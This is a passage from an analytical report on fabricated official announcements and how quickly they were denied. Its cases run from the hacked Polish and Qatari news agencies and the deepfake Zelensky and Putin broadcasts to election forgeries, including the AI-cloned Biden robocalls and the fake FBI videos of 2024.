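| Market recovered by | 1:13 p.m. | 10:11 a.m. |
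| First denial | 1:12 p.m. | Just before 10:30 a.m. |

The false sentence sent from a genuine account in 2013 moved the market at least three times as much as the fake picture did in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because an injured president is more alarming than smoke near an office building, and traders in 2023 could remember being fooled in 2013. A fall of 0.3% is also small enough to happen on an ordinary morning, and Snopes said only that the picture "may have caused" it. Still, the difference suggests that a trusted source mattered more to traders than a striking image.

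In 2023 the market recovered well before the fire department posted its denial, so the denial cannot have caused the recovery. People had probably already realized that the image was fake. It showed part of a rectangular building that looked little like the Pentagon, and a real explosion at the Pentagon would have been on every news channel within minutes. A better forgery would have looked like the right building, but the lack of news coverage would still have exposed it.

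### A call-up notice in Poland, 2024

At 2:00 p.m. on Friday 31 May 2024, an "urgent" report appeared on the service of the state-owned Polish Press Agency (PAP). According to the report, Poland would begin a partial mobilisation on 1 July, calling up 200,000 former soldiers and ordinary civilians and sending them all to Ukraine.

PAP withdrew the report eight minutes later, according to an AP story in The Independent. Fifteen minutes after the report first appeared, PAP stated that it was not the source, according to BECID, a Baltic research centre that studies disinformation. Notes from Poland's *Fake Polish Press Agency reports on sending troops to Ukraine* (2024) recorded that the same text appeared again at 2:20, and PAP withdrew it a second time. The agency had evidently removed the story without locking out the intruder.

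The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, posted on X that the report was false and that everything pointed to a cyberattack. News accounts don't give the time of his post, so the government's correction time is unknown. PAP's correction took at most 15 minutes. For news editors, it was also a same-channel correction, because an agency withdraws a story by notifying the newsrooms that receive it.

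The second appearance could have made people doubt the denial, since a genuine agency seemed to be standing by the story. But the report was easy to disbelieve. AP described it as unprofessional-looking. Only the Polish state could order a mobilisation, and its ministers were saying publicly that they had not. The supposed start was also a month away, which gave people far more time to find out the truth than an order to report for duty that evening would have.

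Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other officials blamed Russian hackers. Poland was nine days from voting in the European Parliament elections, and the story would have suited anyone who wanted Poles to fear the consequences of supporting Ukraine. This suggests a motive but does not prove Russian involvement, and the Russian authorities did not immediately respond to the accusation. Poland later announced $760 million in cybersecurity spending, according to Gregory's *Poland spending 760 million USD on cybersecurity after attack*.

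### A speech that nobody recorded, 2017

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency (QNA) published a report of a speech by the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, at a military graduation ceremony. He supposedly called Iran an Islamic power that it was unwise to confront, defended Hamas, Hezbollah and the Muslim Brotherhood, and suggested that President Trump might not last long in office. Days earlier, Trump had attended a summit in Riyadh where Saudi Arabia and its allies presented Iran as the region's main problem.

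Intruders had planted the report. They also posted on the foreign ministry's Twitter account that Qatar was withdrawing its ambassadors from five Arab countries, according to the Qatari government's account in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Saudi Arabia, UAE, Bahrain block Qatari news website* (2017). They faked the emir's remarks only in writing, unlike the forgers who later put fake presidents on Ukrainian and Russian broadcasts.

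The *Ministry of the Interior Statement on Piracy Crime* (2017), published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 12:13 a.m. as the time the agency's false report was published, though investigators later said the attack began at 12:01. The report disappeared after about half an hour. The government says it sent denials to regional broadcasters within 45 minutes, while The New Arab's *'Fake-news' hack* (2017) reports that the official denial took nearly an hour.

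By then, the remarks were already on television elsewhere. Within minutes, Al Arabiya and Sky News Arabia, which have Saudi and Emirati owners, had picked them up and were accusing Qatar of funding extremists, according to the BBC's *The online war between Qatar and Saudi Arabia*. Saudi government outlets kept repeating the remarks after the denial.

There is strong evidence that the emir never said these things. Television cameras filmed the ceremony, but nobody has produced footage of him making the speech. Al-bab's *Report of Qatar emir's 'inflammatory speech' was faked* (2017) quotes Jassim Mater Kunji, who took part as a cadet, as saying that the emir "didn't make any speech at all". Kunji worked for the Qatari-owned Al Jazeera, so he was not a neutral witness, but many other people in the hall could have contradicted him.

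### Why the neighbours kept using it

Saudi and Emirati media gave reasons for rejecting the denial, some of which sounded sensible. Al Arabiya argued that intruders could hardly have taken over QNA's website and all its social media accounts at once. It also cited the report's appearance in both Arabic and English, and a Qatari television item that gave the emir's remarks. The Emirati paper Gulf News made a similar case in an editorial.

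al-bab's *Qatar's hacking claim* (2017), written while the facts were still in doubt, takes these arguments apart. In the television item the emir is neither seen nor heard speaking, and a voice-over and subtitles repeat the QNA report. Staff who did not know about the intrusion could have copied the story to social media as they would any other. All the supposed confirmations came from one false page. People in Hawaii met the same trap when television and radio repeated the alert on their phones.

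Qatar's denial also had weaknesses. The remarks were close to the country's known positions, and people often blame hackers for statements they regret. Qatar at first offered no evidence beyond its word. Later that morning, QNA's own YouTube channel showed the invented remarks on a ticker under a video, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Independent, *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. Investigators told Gulf Times that they had contained the attack by 3 a.m. but did not regain full control until 7 p.m.

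Reasonable doubt does not explain the tone of the coverage, however. MEMRI's *Uproar In The Gulf Following Alleged Statements By Qatari Emir* (2017) translates an article in which the editor of the Saudi daily Al-Jazirah thanked the emir for finally stating his true positions. He wrote that Qatar had invented the hack after seeing how badly the remarks were received. Readers who accept this theory would take a denial as further evidence of guilt, and a faster or firmer one would only look more desperate to them.

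Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain blocked Qatari news sites soon after the false report appeared, which also made it harder for audiences there to hear Qatar's side. After they broke off relations with Qatar in June, the three governments announced fines or detention for people who expressed sympathy for it, according to OHCHR (2017), the UN human rights office. It is therefore impossible to tell from what people said publicly how many believed the story.

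Some of those who used the story may have known that it was false. US intelligence officials told the Washington Post that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the attack, though they did not know whether the UAE had carried it out itself or paid someone else. The UAE denied any role. Qatar has published weaker evidence, a jump in visits to the QNA site before the false report appeared (45 in about 15 minutes) and a second burst afterwards, mostly from the UAE. Those numbers are very small, and internet traffic can be routed through another country. If the American officials were right, a denial could not have changed the planners' minds, because they already knew the story was false.

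### How far the false report caused the blockade

On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties with Qatar. The three Gulf states also closed their land, sea and air links with it. Qatar's government has called the invented quotes a pretext for these measures. That is probably close to the truth, but the quarrel was much older.

The same three Gulf states had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in March 2014. Freer (2017) sees Qatar's support for Islamist groups, particularly the Muslim Brotherhood, as the root cause of both disputes. Kinninmont (2019), in *The Gulf Divided*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, calls the false report the trigger and the Brotherhood the main reason. The long Saudi statement in The National's *Saudi Arabia statement on severing Qatar ties* lists grievances going back to 1995 but never mentions the emir's supposed speech. The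 UAE's statement, in Emirates 24/7, accuses Qatar of violating the Riyadh summit's declaration on Iran, which may be an indirect reference to the speech.

The media campaign also seems to have started before the hack. Marc Owen Jones (2019), in *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends*, studied automated Twitter accounts, or bots, that spread attacks on Qatar. One sample, dated 20 May 2017, four days before the emir's "speech", contains about 1,500 bots using a hashtag that called Qatar the bankroller of terror. Jones works at a Qatari university, and his method identifies bots by patterns such as account creation dates, so it could misjudge individual accounts, but the date of the sample is hard to dispute.

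He distinguishes between pretexts for aggression that governments create themselves and those they seize on when one happens to come along. Which of these happened in the Gulf depends on whether the American officials were right about the UAE. In either case, the false report gave the governments a fresh insult from the emir to show their own citizens, in place of a complicated dispute about the Brotherhood. It probably also affected the timing. It seems very unlikely that four governments would have imposed a blockade over those remarks alone, or that a perfect denial at 12:14 a.m. would have ended the feud.

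### When a quick denial is enough

The consequences of continuing to believe the falsehood mattered more in these cases than how quickly it was corrected. A trader who still thought at 1:15 p.m. that the White House was on fire would lose money to those who knew better. A Polish editor who ran the mobilisation story after PAP withdrew it would look foolish. Saudi and Emirati editors who kept quoting the remarks falsely attributed to the emir ran no such risk, and were publishing what their governments wanted to hear.

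Qatar's denial offers a rough test of this, since everyone in the region received the same one. The Qatari Government Communications Office's *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News* claims that media promptly acknowledged the denial everywhere except in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Qatar had an obvious interest in singling out those two countries, and the claim is too simple. The editor of a newspaper in Kuwait, which stayed neutral and tried to mediate, also found the denial insufficient, but he was open to persuasion. He wanted a statement from the top of the Qatari government, not from an unnamed official, and saw the affair as a chance for Qatar to reassure its neighbours.

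Qatar could have published the complete film of the ceremony within hours, which might have persuaded people like him. Instead, the interior ministry investigated with help from the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency and released its first findings on 7 June, two days after the blockade began.

A false report of an explosion is also easier to disprove than a false report of a speech. Anyone near the White House or the Pentagon could see that the building was intact, so the officials' denials only confirmed what witnesses and cameras already showed. Qatar's best argument was that no recording of the speech existed, and that argument is much weaker now that forgers can make a recording with voice-cloning software.

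## Fake presidents on Ukrainian and Russian broadcasts, 2022 and 2023

On 16 March 2022 a fake President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and on 5 June 2023 a fake President Vladimir Putin told Russians near the border to flee an invasion. Intruders put out both messages through hijacked news outlets. The fake Zelensky seems to have fooled few Ukrainians. The fake Putin was better made and much easier to believe. But nobody surveyed either audience, so nobody knows how many people believed the messages.

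### A surrender that Ukraine had predicted

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a Ukrainian government centre for information security warned on Facebook about a fake surrender. "Imagine seeing Vladimir Zelensky on TV making a surrender statement," it wrote, in a translation that IFLScience published. The post explained that such a video would be made with software to spread panic and get troops to retreat. Warning people of a falsehood before they meet it is called prebunking, and this example was unusually specific because it gave the speaker, the message and the method. Ukraine's military intelligence agency released its own video about deepfakes that month, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022).

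At about 12:30 p.m. on 16 March 2022, the news ticker on the television channel Ukraine 24 showed a surrender message in Zelensky's name. According to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, the message urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and claimed that Zelensky had failed to take the Donbas region and had fled Kyiv.

Thalen's *Hackers drop deepfake of Zelenskyy ordering troops to surrender* reports that intruders also put a video of about a minute on the website of Segodnya, a Ukrainian tabloid. In it, the fake president said the defence had failed, announced his resignation, and told Ukrainians to go home to their families. IFLScience described the deepfake as broadcast on Ukraine 24. But the channel's statement, reprinted in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), mentions only the ticker and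 the website, so television viewers probably read about the surrender without seeing the fake president.

The video was clumsy. The head was the wrong size for the body, the body hardly moved, and the lighting on the face did not match the rest. The lips followed the words passably, but viewers noticed that the accent was wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, said the voice sounded choppy and machine-made, while a spokesman for the security company Check Point told Fox News that it "was done very well". Meta's head of security policy called the video a deepfake, but Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that verifies video, wanted a closer examination before deciding whether the forgers had used AI.

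### Zelensky's reply

The first denial came after at most about 29 minutes. *"Zelenskyy surrender" statement appears on live TV, President reacts* (Petrenko, 2022) is timestamped 12:59 p.m. and already quotes the channel's denial and a new video from Zelensky. Zelensky called the message a "childish provocation" and suggested that the Russian soldiers should be the ones to put down their weapons and go home.

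Zelensky may have answered the fake video before most people had seen it. Petrenko's article describes the ticker and the hacked website but mentions no video of the president. In Detector Media's *Zelensky said it was difficult to be president and announced Ukraine's capitulation*, too, the ticker message comes before the video appears online. If he did answer that early, many people who came across the deepfake that afternoon had already heard that the surrender was false.

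Ukraine 24 published its denial on Facebook, and Zelensky published his on his social media accounts. Reports from that day do not mention a correction on the ticker, so it is unknown when, or whether, one ran there. Viewers who saw the ticker but did not use social media might have had to wait for a news bulletin to learn that the message was false.

Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the video. Meta also alerted other platforms, while Twitter allowed copies that people posted to expose the fake. These measures did not cover VKontakte, the Russian social network, where accounts spread the surrender messages further. DFRLab found commenters in Russia who thought that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind. They fitted his denial into their belief that the video was real, much as some Gulf editors took Qatar's denial as a sign of guilt.

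Hetzner and Kahn (2022) overstated the evidence when they wrote, in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, that the attempt "didn't fool anyone". The evidence is mostly mockery on social media from people who had spotted the fake, and people who briefly believed it had little reason to mention it afterwards. The forgers' most important audience was presumably soldiers at the front, and no published research shows how many of them saw the message or what they thought of it. The accounts from that day do not describe any unit that stopped fighting because of it.

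The culprit is also unknown. Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers", and Russia had an obvious motive, but nobody has published firm evidence that the Russian government was responsible.

### A fake Putin in a real border crisis

The fake Putin address described an invasion close to what was already happening. From 22 May 2023, Russian volunteers fighting on Ukraine's side had been raiding the Belgorod region, destroying border posts and briefly holding small towns. Border guards had abandoned their posts, according to *The Belgorod syndrome* (2023) from OSW, a Warsaw research centre. On 1 June the volunteers announced a new incursion aimed at the town of Shebekino. Global Voices' *The war has spread to the territory of Russia* (2023) reported that the local authorities gave no official evacuation order but urged people to leave "if needed". Residents therefore had good reason to expect a clearer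 instruction from Moscow.

In a fake address broadcast on Monday 5 June 2023, a voice resembling Putin's announced that Ukrainian troops, armed by NATO, had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions at four that morning. He declared martial law there, told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia, and promised to sign a decree on full mobilisation that day. The television version carried a caption announcing an emergency address by the president.

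The script also used phrases from wartime speeches of 1941. Bloomberg (2023) noted that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave 4 a.m. as the time of the German invasion and closed his speech with the same promise of victory. The fake Putin's greeting, "brothers and sisters", came from a speech Stalin gave eleven days later. A Russian audience would recognise these phrases, which suited a leader announcing a war for survival.

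The Moscow-based broadcaster Mir said that intruders had replaced the content of its television and radio news programmes from 12:41 to 1:18 p.m., according to *Hack into Mir TV, Mir Radio illegal, broadcasting restored*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Mir did not say how long the address lasted or how often it played during those 37 minutes.

Only the hijacking of Mir's channels is certain. According to The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023), Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, mentioned "some other networks" without naming them, and the radio broadcasts aired in the Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions. Rostov's government denied that anyone had hacked a local station, and the editor of Ataman FM, the station named in social media posts, told TASS the same. The reports and the denials could both be true, because listeners in Rostov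 may have heard the address on Mir. However, local officials also had an interest in playing down the incident.

Belgorod's officials and most news reports called the address a deepfake. This is probably right, but Doak (2023), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, cautioned that too little was known about how the forgers had made it. Doak found the video reasonably good. Some wrinkles seemed to vanish from the face, but viewers were unlikely to notice that on a trusted television channel, and radio listeners could not see it.

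### Hours to a denial from the Kremlin

Nobody has published an exact time for the first denial. Peskov told reporters that the messages were "utterly fake", and RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says Putin Mobilization Announcement Broadcast On Radio Stations Was 'Fake'* put his statement hours after the broadcasts. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Faked Putin TV Speech of Attack on Russia, Kremlin Says* (2023) has a timestamp equivalent to 6:14 p.m. in Moscow, so his denial came at most 333 minutes after the intrusion began. Officials in the border regions may have denied the messages sooner, but the reports do not give the times of their statements.

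Mir's normal programmes returned at 1:18, but listeners could not tell from that alone that the address was false, and anyone who had switched off the radio after hearing the order to evacuate would have missed the change. Mir later issued a statement calling the content "an absolute fake and provocation". Reports do not mention whether it also broadcast a correction.

Some of the official wording was weak. According to TASS's *Situation in Voronezh Region under control*, Voronezh's government announced on Telegram that residents were reporting "more hacks" of radio frequencies, that the situation was under control and that there was no reason for concern. The quoted passages do not mention the president or say that the invasion was invented. People who already believed the address might have read them as the reassurance any government gives during an attack.

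The next day journalists asked Peskov whether the authorities were really discussing martial law or mobilisation. He replied "I am unaware of that", TASS's *Kremlin unaware of possibility of declaring martial law in border regions* reported. He had firmly denied the speech but did not rule out the measures in it, which mattered more to families with sons of military age.

There is very little evidence of how people reacted. Kyle Walter, head of research at Logically, told Doak that the larger Russian Telegram channels showed no sign of mass confusion or panic, and that claims of panic near the border were hard to confirm. But large channels are a poor guide to what happened in a few border districts. Figures for emergency calls, road traffic or fuel sales might have shown a reaction, but nobody seems to have published any. DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message*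 (2023) noted that people were already leaving the Belgorod region to escape shelling, so even those figures would be hard to interpret.

The best evidence of disbelief comes from Voronezh, where some residents reported the broadcast to the authorities as a hack and so presumably did not believe it. Earlier hijackings may have helped them recognise it. In February 2023 officials had announced that "enemies" had interfered with radio broadcasts in the nearby southern regions of Stavropol and Belgorod. Listeners who remembered this could explain a strange announcement as another hijacking, though no one had warned them specifically about a fake Putin.

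### Why the Russian fake was more dangerous

| | Fake Zelensky, 2022 | Fake Putin, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked channel | Ukraine 24's ticker; Segodnya's website | Mir television and radio |
| Instruction | Lay down your weapons | Evacuate deeper into Russia |
| Fit with recent events | Poor | Good |
| Specific official warning beforehand | Two weeks earlier | None reported |
| First denial | At most about 29 minutes | At most 333 minutes (Kremlin) |
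| Who issued the denial | Zelensky and the channel | Peskov, regional officials and Mir |
| Measured belief | None | None |

Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that specialises in detecting fake media, credited Ukraine's advance warnings and Zelensky's quick response with slowing the video's spread in the West. Both probably helped, but the forgery was also poor, and its call to surrender was hard to believe because Zelensky had spent three weeks telling the country to fight. One event is not enough to tell how much each factor mattered. A better video with no advance warning might also have failed, because soldiers would probably have asked their commanders before surrendering.

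People could act on the evacuation order in the Russian message at once, without anyone's permission. A family near Shebekino that heard it could have been on the road within ten minutes, long before any denial. The promise of a mobilisation decree was less urgent and easier to check, because people would see by evening that no decree had appeared.

Trust in the person issuing the denial also differed. Zelensky was well placed to rebut a fake of himself because he regularly posted videos on his official accounts, often against the same background, so Ukrainians knew where to look for him. Snopes noted that the surrender video had never appeared there. Putin left the denial to his spokesman, which was probably enough for most Russians who trusted state media, but they were also the people most likely to have believed the fake on Mir. Walter argued that many people still assume official television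 and radio have verified what they broadcast, particularly in countries where the state controls both tightly.

Phillip Ingram, a former military intelligence officer, thought the hoax might make such viewers wonder what else on state television was untrue. It could equally have made them doubt only broadcasts that upset them. No published survey has tested either idea.

### Doubting the real footage

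Ukraine's warnings may have made people doubt real broadcasts. After the fake Zelensky appeared, Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics, predicted that some people would ask "is this real?" the next time the president appeared on television. Such doubt helps anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend."

Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, looked for such doubts on Twitter. They found 4,869 posts from the first seven months of 2022 that contained "deepfake" along with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". Removing bare news headlines, duplicates, posts with too little text and posts not in English, German or French left 1,231. They read these and sorted them into themes, with one researcher doing most of the sorting.

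In 85 of the tweets, about 7%, people said that fear of deepfakes had undermined their trust in footage from the war. In 60, people called genuine material fake, and in 11 they correctly identified a deepfake. One common target was a real video in which a recording flaw made Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. Some users took this as proof that he was ill or in hiding. Another 155 tweets contained conspiracy theories about deepfaked world leaders, and in 21, people called the whole war a deepfake.

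Attempts to teach people about fakes sometimes backfired. The Ukrainian government released a computer-generated video of Paris under bombardment to show Europeans what war would feel like, and an openly labelled deepfake of Putin confessing to war crimes. Some Twitter users responded that a government able to make such videos could also have faked its evidence against Russia. Twomey and colleagues advise governments that depend on public trust not to use deepfakes in their messages. The advice is sensible, although it is based on only about 15 distrustful tweets.

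News reports may have added to the confusion. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna held video calls with someone who looked like the mayor of Kyiv, Vitali Klitschko. Many reports called the impostor a deepfake, but the video may have been just re-edited clips from an old interview. People who hear that deepfakes can already be used in live conversations have more reason to doubt genuine calls, so Twomey and colleagues ask journalists to use the label carefully.

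The study shows that these doubts existed but not that the deepfakes or the warnings caused them. In 2012, before the word "deepfake" existed, someone who thought a war was invented would probably have used another word to say so. The researchers often could not tell whether a tweet was serious, and some tweets may have come from paid propagandists. They also left out tweets in Russian and Ukrainian, so the study provides no direct evidence about the two populations the forgers were trying to reach.

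The search also over-represented sceptics. As the researchers acknowledge, people who took the fake Zelensky for the real one would not have used the word "deepfake". The finding that almost no tweets expressed belief in a real deepfake was therefore close to inevitable. The comparison between 60 false accusations and 11 correct ones is less affected. But it leaves out another 25 tweets that explained why a video was not a deepfake, so careful checking was more common than it suggests.

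In 28 tweets, people suggested hacking Russian television or news sites to show a fake Putin, and some imagined him admitting the truth about the war. Whoever hijacked Mir the following year also broadcast a fake Putin, but used it to frighten people.

### Later hijackings with and without AI

Well-documented cases of a fake leader on a hijacked broadcast are rare. Most hijackings reported around the time of the Putin address used simpler material. Several cable channels in Russian-occupied Crimea showed a genuine video from Ukraine's defence ministry about its coming offensive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Hackers air Putin deepfakes on Russian TV, radio ahead of Ukraine’s counteroffensive*. On 12 June, a Russian national holiday, radio stations in the Stavropol and Krasnodar regions played air-raid sirens and told listeners to take shelter from rockets. Social media users reported hearing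 the same false alarm in Kazan and Ufa, hundreds of kilometres from the front, according to RFE/RL's *Air War*.

The sirens needed no AI and may have been at least as frightening as the fake president. They could also do more lasting harm, because residents near the front depend on real sirens. Bogdan Litvin, who coordinates the Russian anti-war movement Vesna, thought that sirens and rocket warnings would increase fear but not opposition to the war, and might even make people rally around the authorities for a while.

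In March and April 2024, pro-Russian hackers took over the satellite feeds of several European channels, including BabyTV, a channel for small children. They mostly showed patriotic music videos, which viewers were unlikely to mistake for official announcements.

In 2022 Hetzner and Kahn estimated that only a few dozen people could make a truly convincing deepfake. Cheap video generators have since made that skill unnecessary. Getting a fake onto a real channel is still difficult, as Doak noted in 2023, so the security of stations' equipment now probably limits broadcasts like these more than the quality of the fakes does.

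## Fabricated announcements around elections, 2024 to 2026

Forgers can mislead voters without breaking into a television station. In 2024 and 2025, they spread false election news in Bangladesh, the United States and Ireland through Facebook pages, automated phone calls and short videos. In these forgeries, candidates withdrew, a president told his supporters not to vote, and the FBI warned of terrorists at polling places.

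The people and agencies impersonated in these fake announcements denied them, mostly before voting ended. There is no evidence that any of the announcements changed an election result, but nobody has measured how many people they kept from voting.

### Candidates who had not withdrawn

Around the time of Bangladesh's general election on 7 January 2024, Facebook videos appeared to show two independent candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, withdrawing and asking their supporters to vote for a rival. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM (2024) dates both videos to the eve of the poll, but *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, Raso's article for the Bangladeshi fact-checkers Dismislab, dates Nigar's to polling day.

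The forgers had animated still photographs and added computer-generated speech. Nigar's photograph came from her own Facebook profile. Her lip movements did not match the words, and the voice was nothing like hers.

The same people probably made both videos. Aman noted in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* that the wording was very similar and that the two Facebook pages that spread them had opened on the same day. In both seats the main rival came from the Jatiya Party, and the ruling Awami League had no candidate. In Nigar's seat the League had withdrawn its candidate under a deal with the Jatiya Party, so voters might well have believed the caption's claim that she was stepping aside out of respect for the prime minister's decision. The deal suggests that the Jatiya Party stood to gain from the videos, but it doesn't show who made them.

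Nigar posted denials on her two Facebook pages, along with pictures of herself visiting polling centres. The pictures were good evidence that she had not withdrawn, but the pages had only about 10,500 likes between them, and the two seats had about 720,000 voters. It is unclear whether Facebook removed the videos in time. BOOM reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, took down Bangladeshi deepfakes after a Financial Times article, but that article seems to date from mid-December, before the withdrawal videos appeared.

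Nigar won her seat. Begum lost hers by fewer than 3,000 votes, so the forged video could have decided the result if it moved 1,500 voters from her to the winner. Nobody knows whether that many people even saw it. Aman takes comments such as "Good news" as a sign that many viewers believed the video, but supporters of Begum's rival or fake accounts could also have posted them.

Other forgers faked withdrawals without AI. One opened a Facebook account in a candidate's name, and another altered a news channel's graphic. A third candidate said that someone had hacked his real account to announce his withdrawal. Forgers were still using such methods at the next general election, in February 2026. Chakma, also of Dismislab, describes false claims that two independents in Khagrachhari had quit. One came with a forged headline card from the news site CHTNews, which called it a fake the same day.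 Such a card takes minutes to make and lacks the lip movements and voice that can expose a fake video.

### An AI copy of President Biden

At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to a street magician who knew how to use AI voice software. By 10:13 Kramer had two recordings imitating President Biden's voice, for which the magician received $150. These details come from the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer.

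The fake Biden told New Hampshire Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" instead of voting in the presidential primary that Tuesday. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Kramer included "malarkey", a word Biden is known for, because it "gets people's attention".

Kramer also chose the number that would appear on people's phones. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. Kramer wanted a local number because people would be more likely to answer.

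The calls began on Sunday evening, about a day and a half before most polls opened, and the calling company had made 9,581 by 7:12 p.m. At about 6:17 a puzzled recipient called the number on his screen and reached the former chair, who received 10 more calls by about 8:00. With Kramer's permission, the company had added a closing line telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. The line made the message look like ordinary campaigning, but it also put recipients in touch with someone who could tell them it was false.

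The former chair spent that evening and the next day correcting the story, and reported the call to the state attorney general on Monday morning. The attorney general's office announced an investigation the same day, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). The White House press secretary also said on Monday, apparently by 3:51 p.m., that the call was fake. The first public denial therefore came before polling day, at most 22 hours after the calls began, but recipients who did not follow the news might have missed it.

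Kramer later said he had wanted to warn people about AI. He told investigators that he had picked the former chair partly for their media contacts, which supports his account, since someone who wanted the call to stay secret would have avoided such a person. His other actions are harder to explain as a warning. On Monday he sent the magician a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and later told him that nobody could trace the calls. The magician said Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer accepted responsibility only on 26 February, three days after the magician went public.

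### A fine, an acquittal and an undefended lawsuit

The calls were easier to trace than Kramer expected. An industry group that tracks illegal calls found that Lingo Telecom had put several of them on the phone network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which named a sister company, Voice Broadcasting. Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client.

| Proceeding | Main legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
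| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million fine |
| FCC against Lingo | Caller ID checks | $1 million settlement |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression; impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 charges |
| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer | Voting Rights Act; federal and state phone laws | $7,500 for each voter; nationwide injunction |

The FCC also adopted a ruling on AI voices ten days after the primary and released it on 8 February 2024. The *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law restricting calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", covers AI voices. The commission announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, but JD Supra, a legal publishing site, points out that the ruling does not ban them outright. They fall under the existing rules, which generally require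 the recipient's consent, so a campaign can still use a cloned voice to call people who have agreed to such calls.

Kramer's fine did not depend on that ruling because the FCC relied on a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a misleading number in order to defraud or cause harm (Inside Global Tech, 2024). The commission verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It had to prove Kramer's intent but not that anyone had believed the calls, a great advantage when nobody can show who stayed home as a result. The law would not have covered the same fake Biden calls if they had displayed Kramer's own number.

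In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that his lawyers called the early primary a meaningless straw poll, to which the suppression law did not apply, because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. They also argued that he had impersonated no candidate, because the message did not give Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there. Neither argument would much help someone who made the same call before a general election, so the acquittal depended heavily on the unusual circumstances of that primary.

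Kramer did lose the civil case, but he never appeared in court to defend himself. When a defendant defaults, the court treats the facts in the complaint as true. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), issued by a magistrate judge in October, found him liable on all four claims, and the court later entered judgment against him. The injunction bars him from using faked recordings of real people without their consent in automated election calls anywhere in the country.

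The League of Women Voters, which brought the case with three voters, called the judgment a "critical precedent". That seems too strong for a case that ended uncontested. Courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, and the judge assumed that they could without deciding the question.

Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine. The phone companies had more to lose, and Lingo paid $1 million and agreed to check more carefully who its customers are. Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted in a settlement that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters. Thousands of calls have to pass through companies like these, so stricter checks there may stop more forgeries than the threat of prosecution.

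### Warnings in the FBI's name

In one fake news clip, the FBI supposedly advised Americans to vote remotely because of a high terror threat at polling stations. The clip was on X by Monday 4 November 2024, the day before the election. By then, most people who had not already arranged a postal ballot could no longer vote remotely, so following the advice would have meant not voting.

X suspended the account that had posted the clip on Monday afternoon, and the FBI said on Tuesday that the video was "not authentic", according to CBS News. The bureau had already said on 2 November that two other videos were fake, including one about arrests for ballot fraud, and had told voters to get their information from sources such as their local election office (Barr, 2024). On Monday, the FBI and two other federal agencies warned that they expected foreign influence operations, particularly Russian ones,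 to intensify through election day (ODNI, 2024).

More forgeries followed on election day, including a fake press release about rigged voting in prisons, according to the Associated Press' *FBI warns voters of fabricated videos misusing its name and insignia* (2024). PBS (2024) published another list of FBI denials at 9:14 p.m. Eastern time, after polls had closed in the eastern states. One video advised schools to suspend classes until 11 November because of possible shootings and riots.

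One forged FBI statement asked journalists not to report attacks at polling stations, supposedly because coverage might encourage more. People usually check an alarming claim by looking for it in the news, which is how the fake picture of the Pentagon was exposed in 2023. A reader who believed this statement would have expected to find no coverage and might have taken its absence as confirmation.

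Antibot4Navalny, a research group that tracks Russian disinformation, told CBS that the Russian group behind two earlier fake FBI videos probably made the terror clip. The FBI had blamed Russian actors for other forgeries in the previous two weeks but did not say who made these videos.

It is unclear how many real people saw these videos. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, examined the post of an earlier fake FBI video that included an invented quotation from him. According to PolitiFact, he wrote that all its views, shares and likes came from hired networks of automated accounts, and that the Russian effort had had "zero impact". He knows the campaign well, but he could not measure its impact. Still, false view counts make the figures on a post a poor guide to how many voters it reached.

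### A fake bulletin in Ireland

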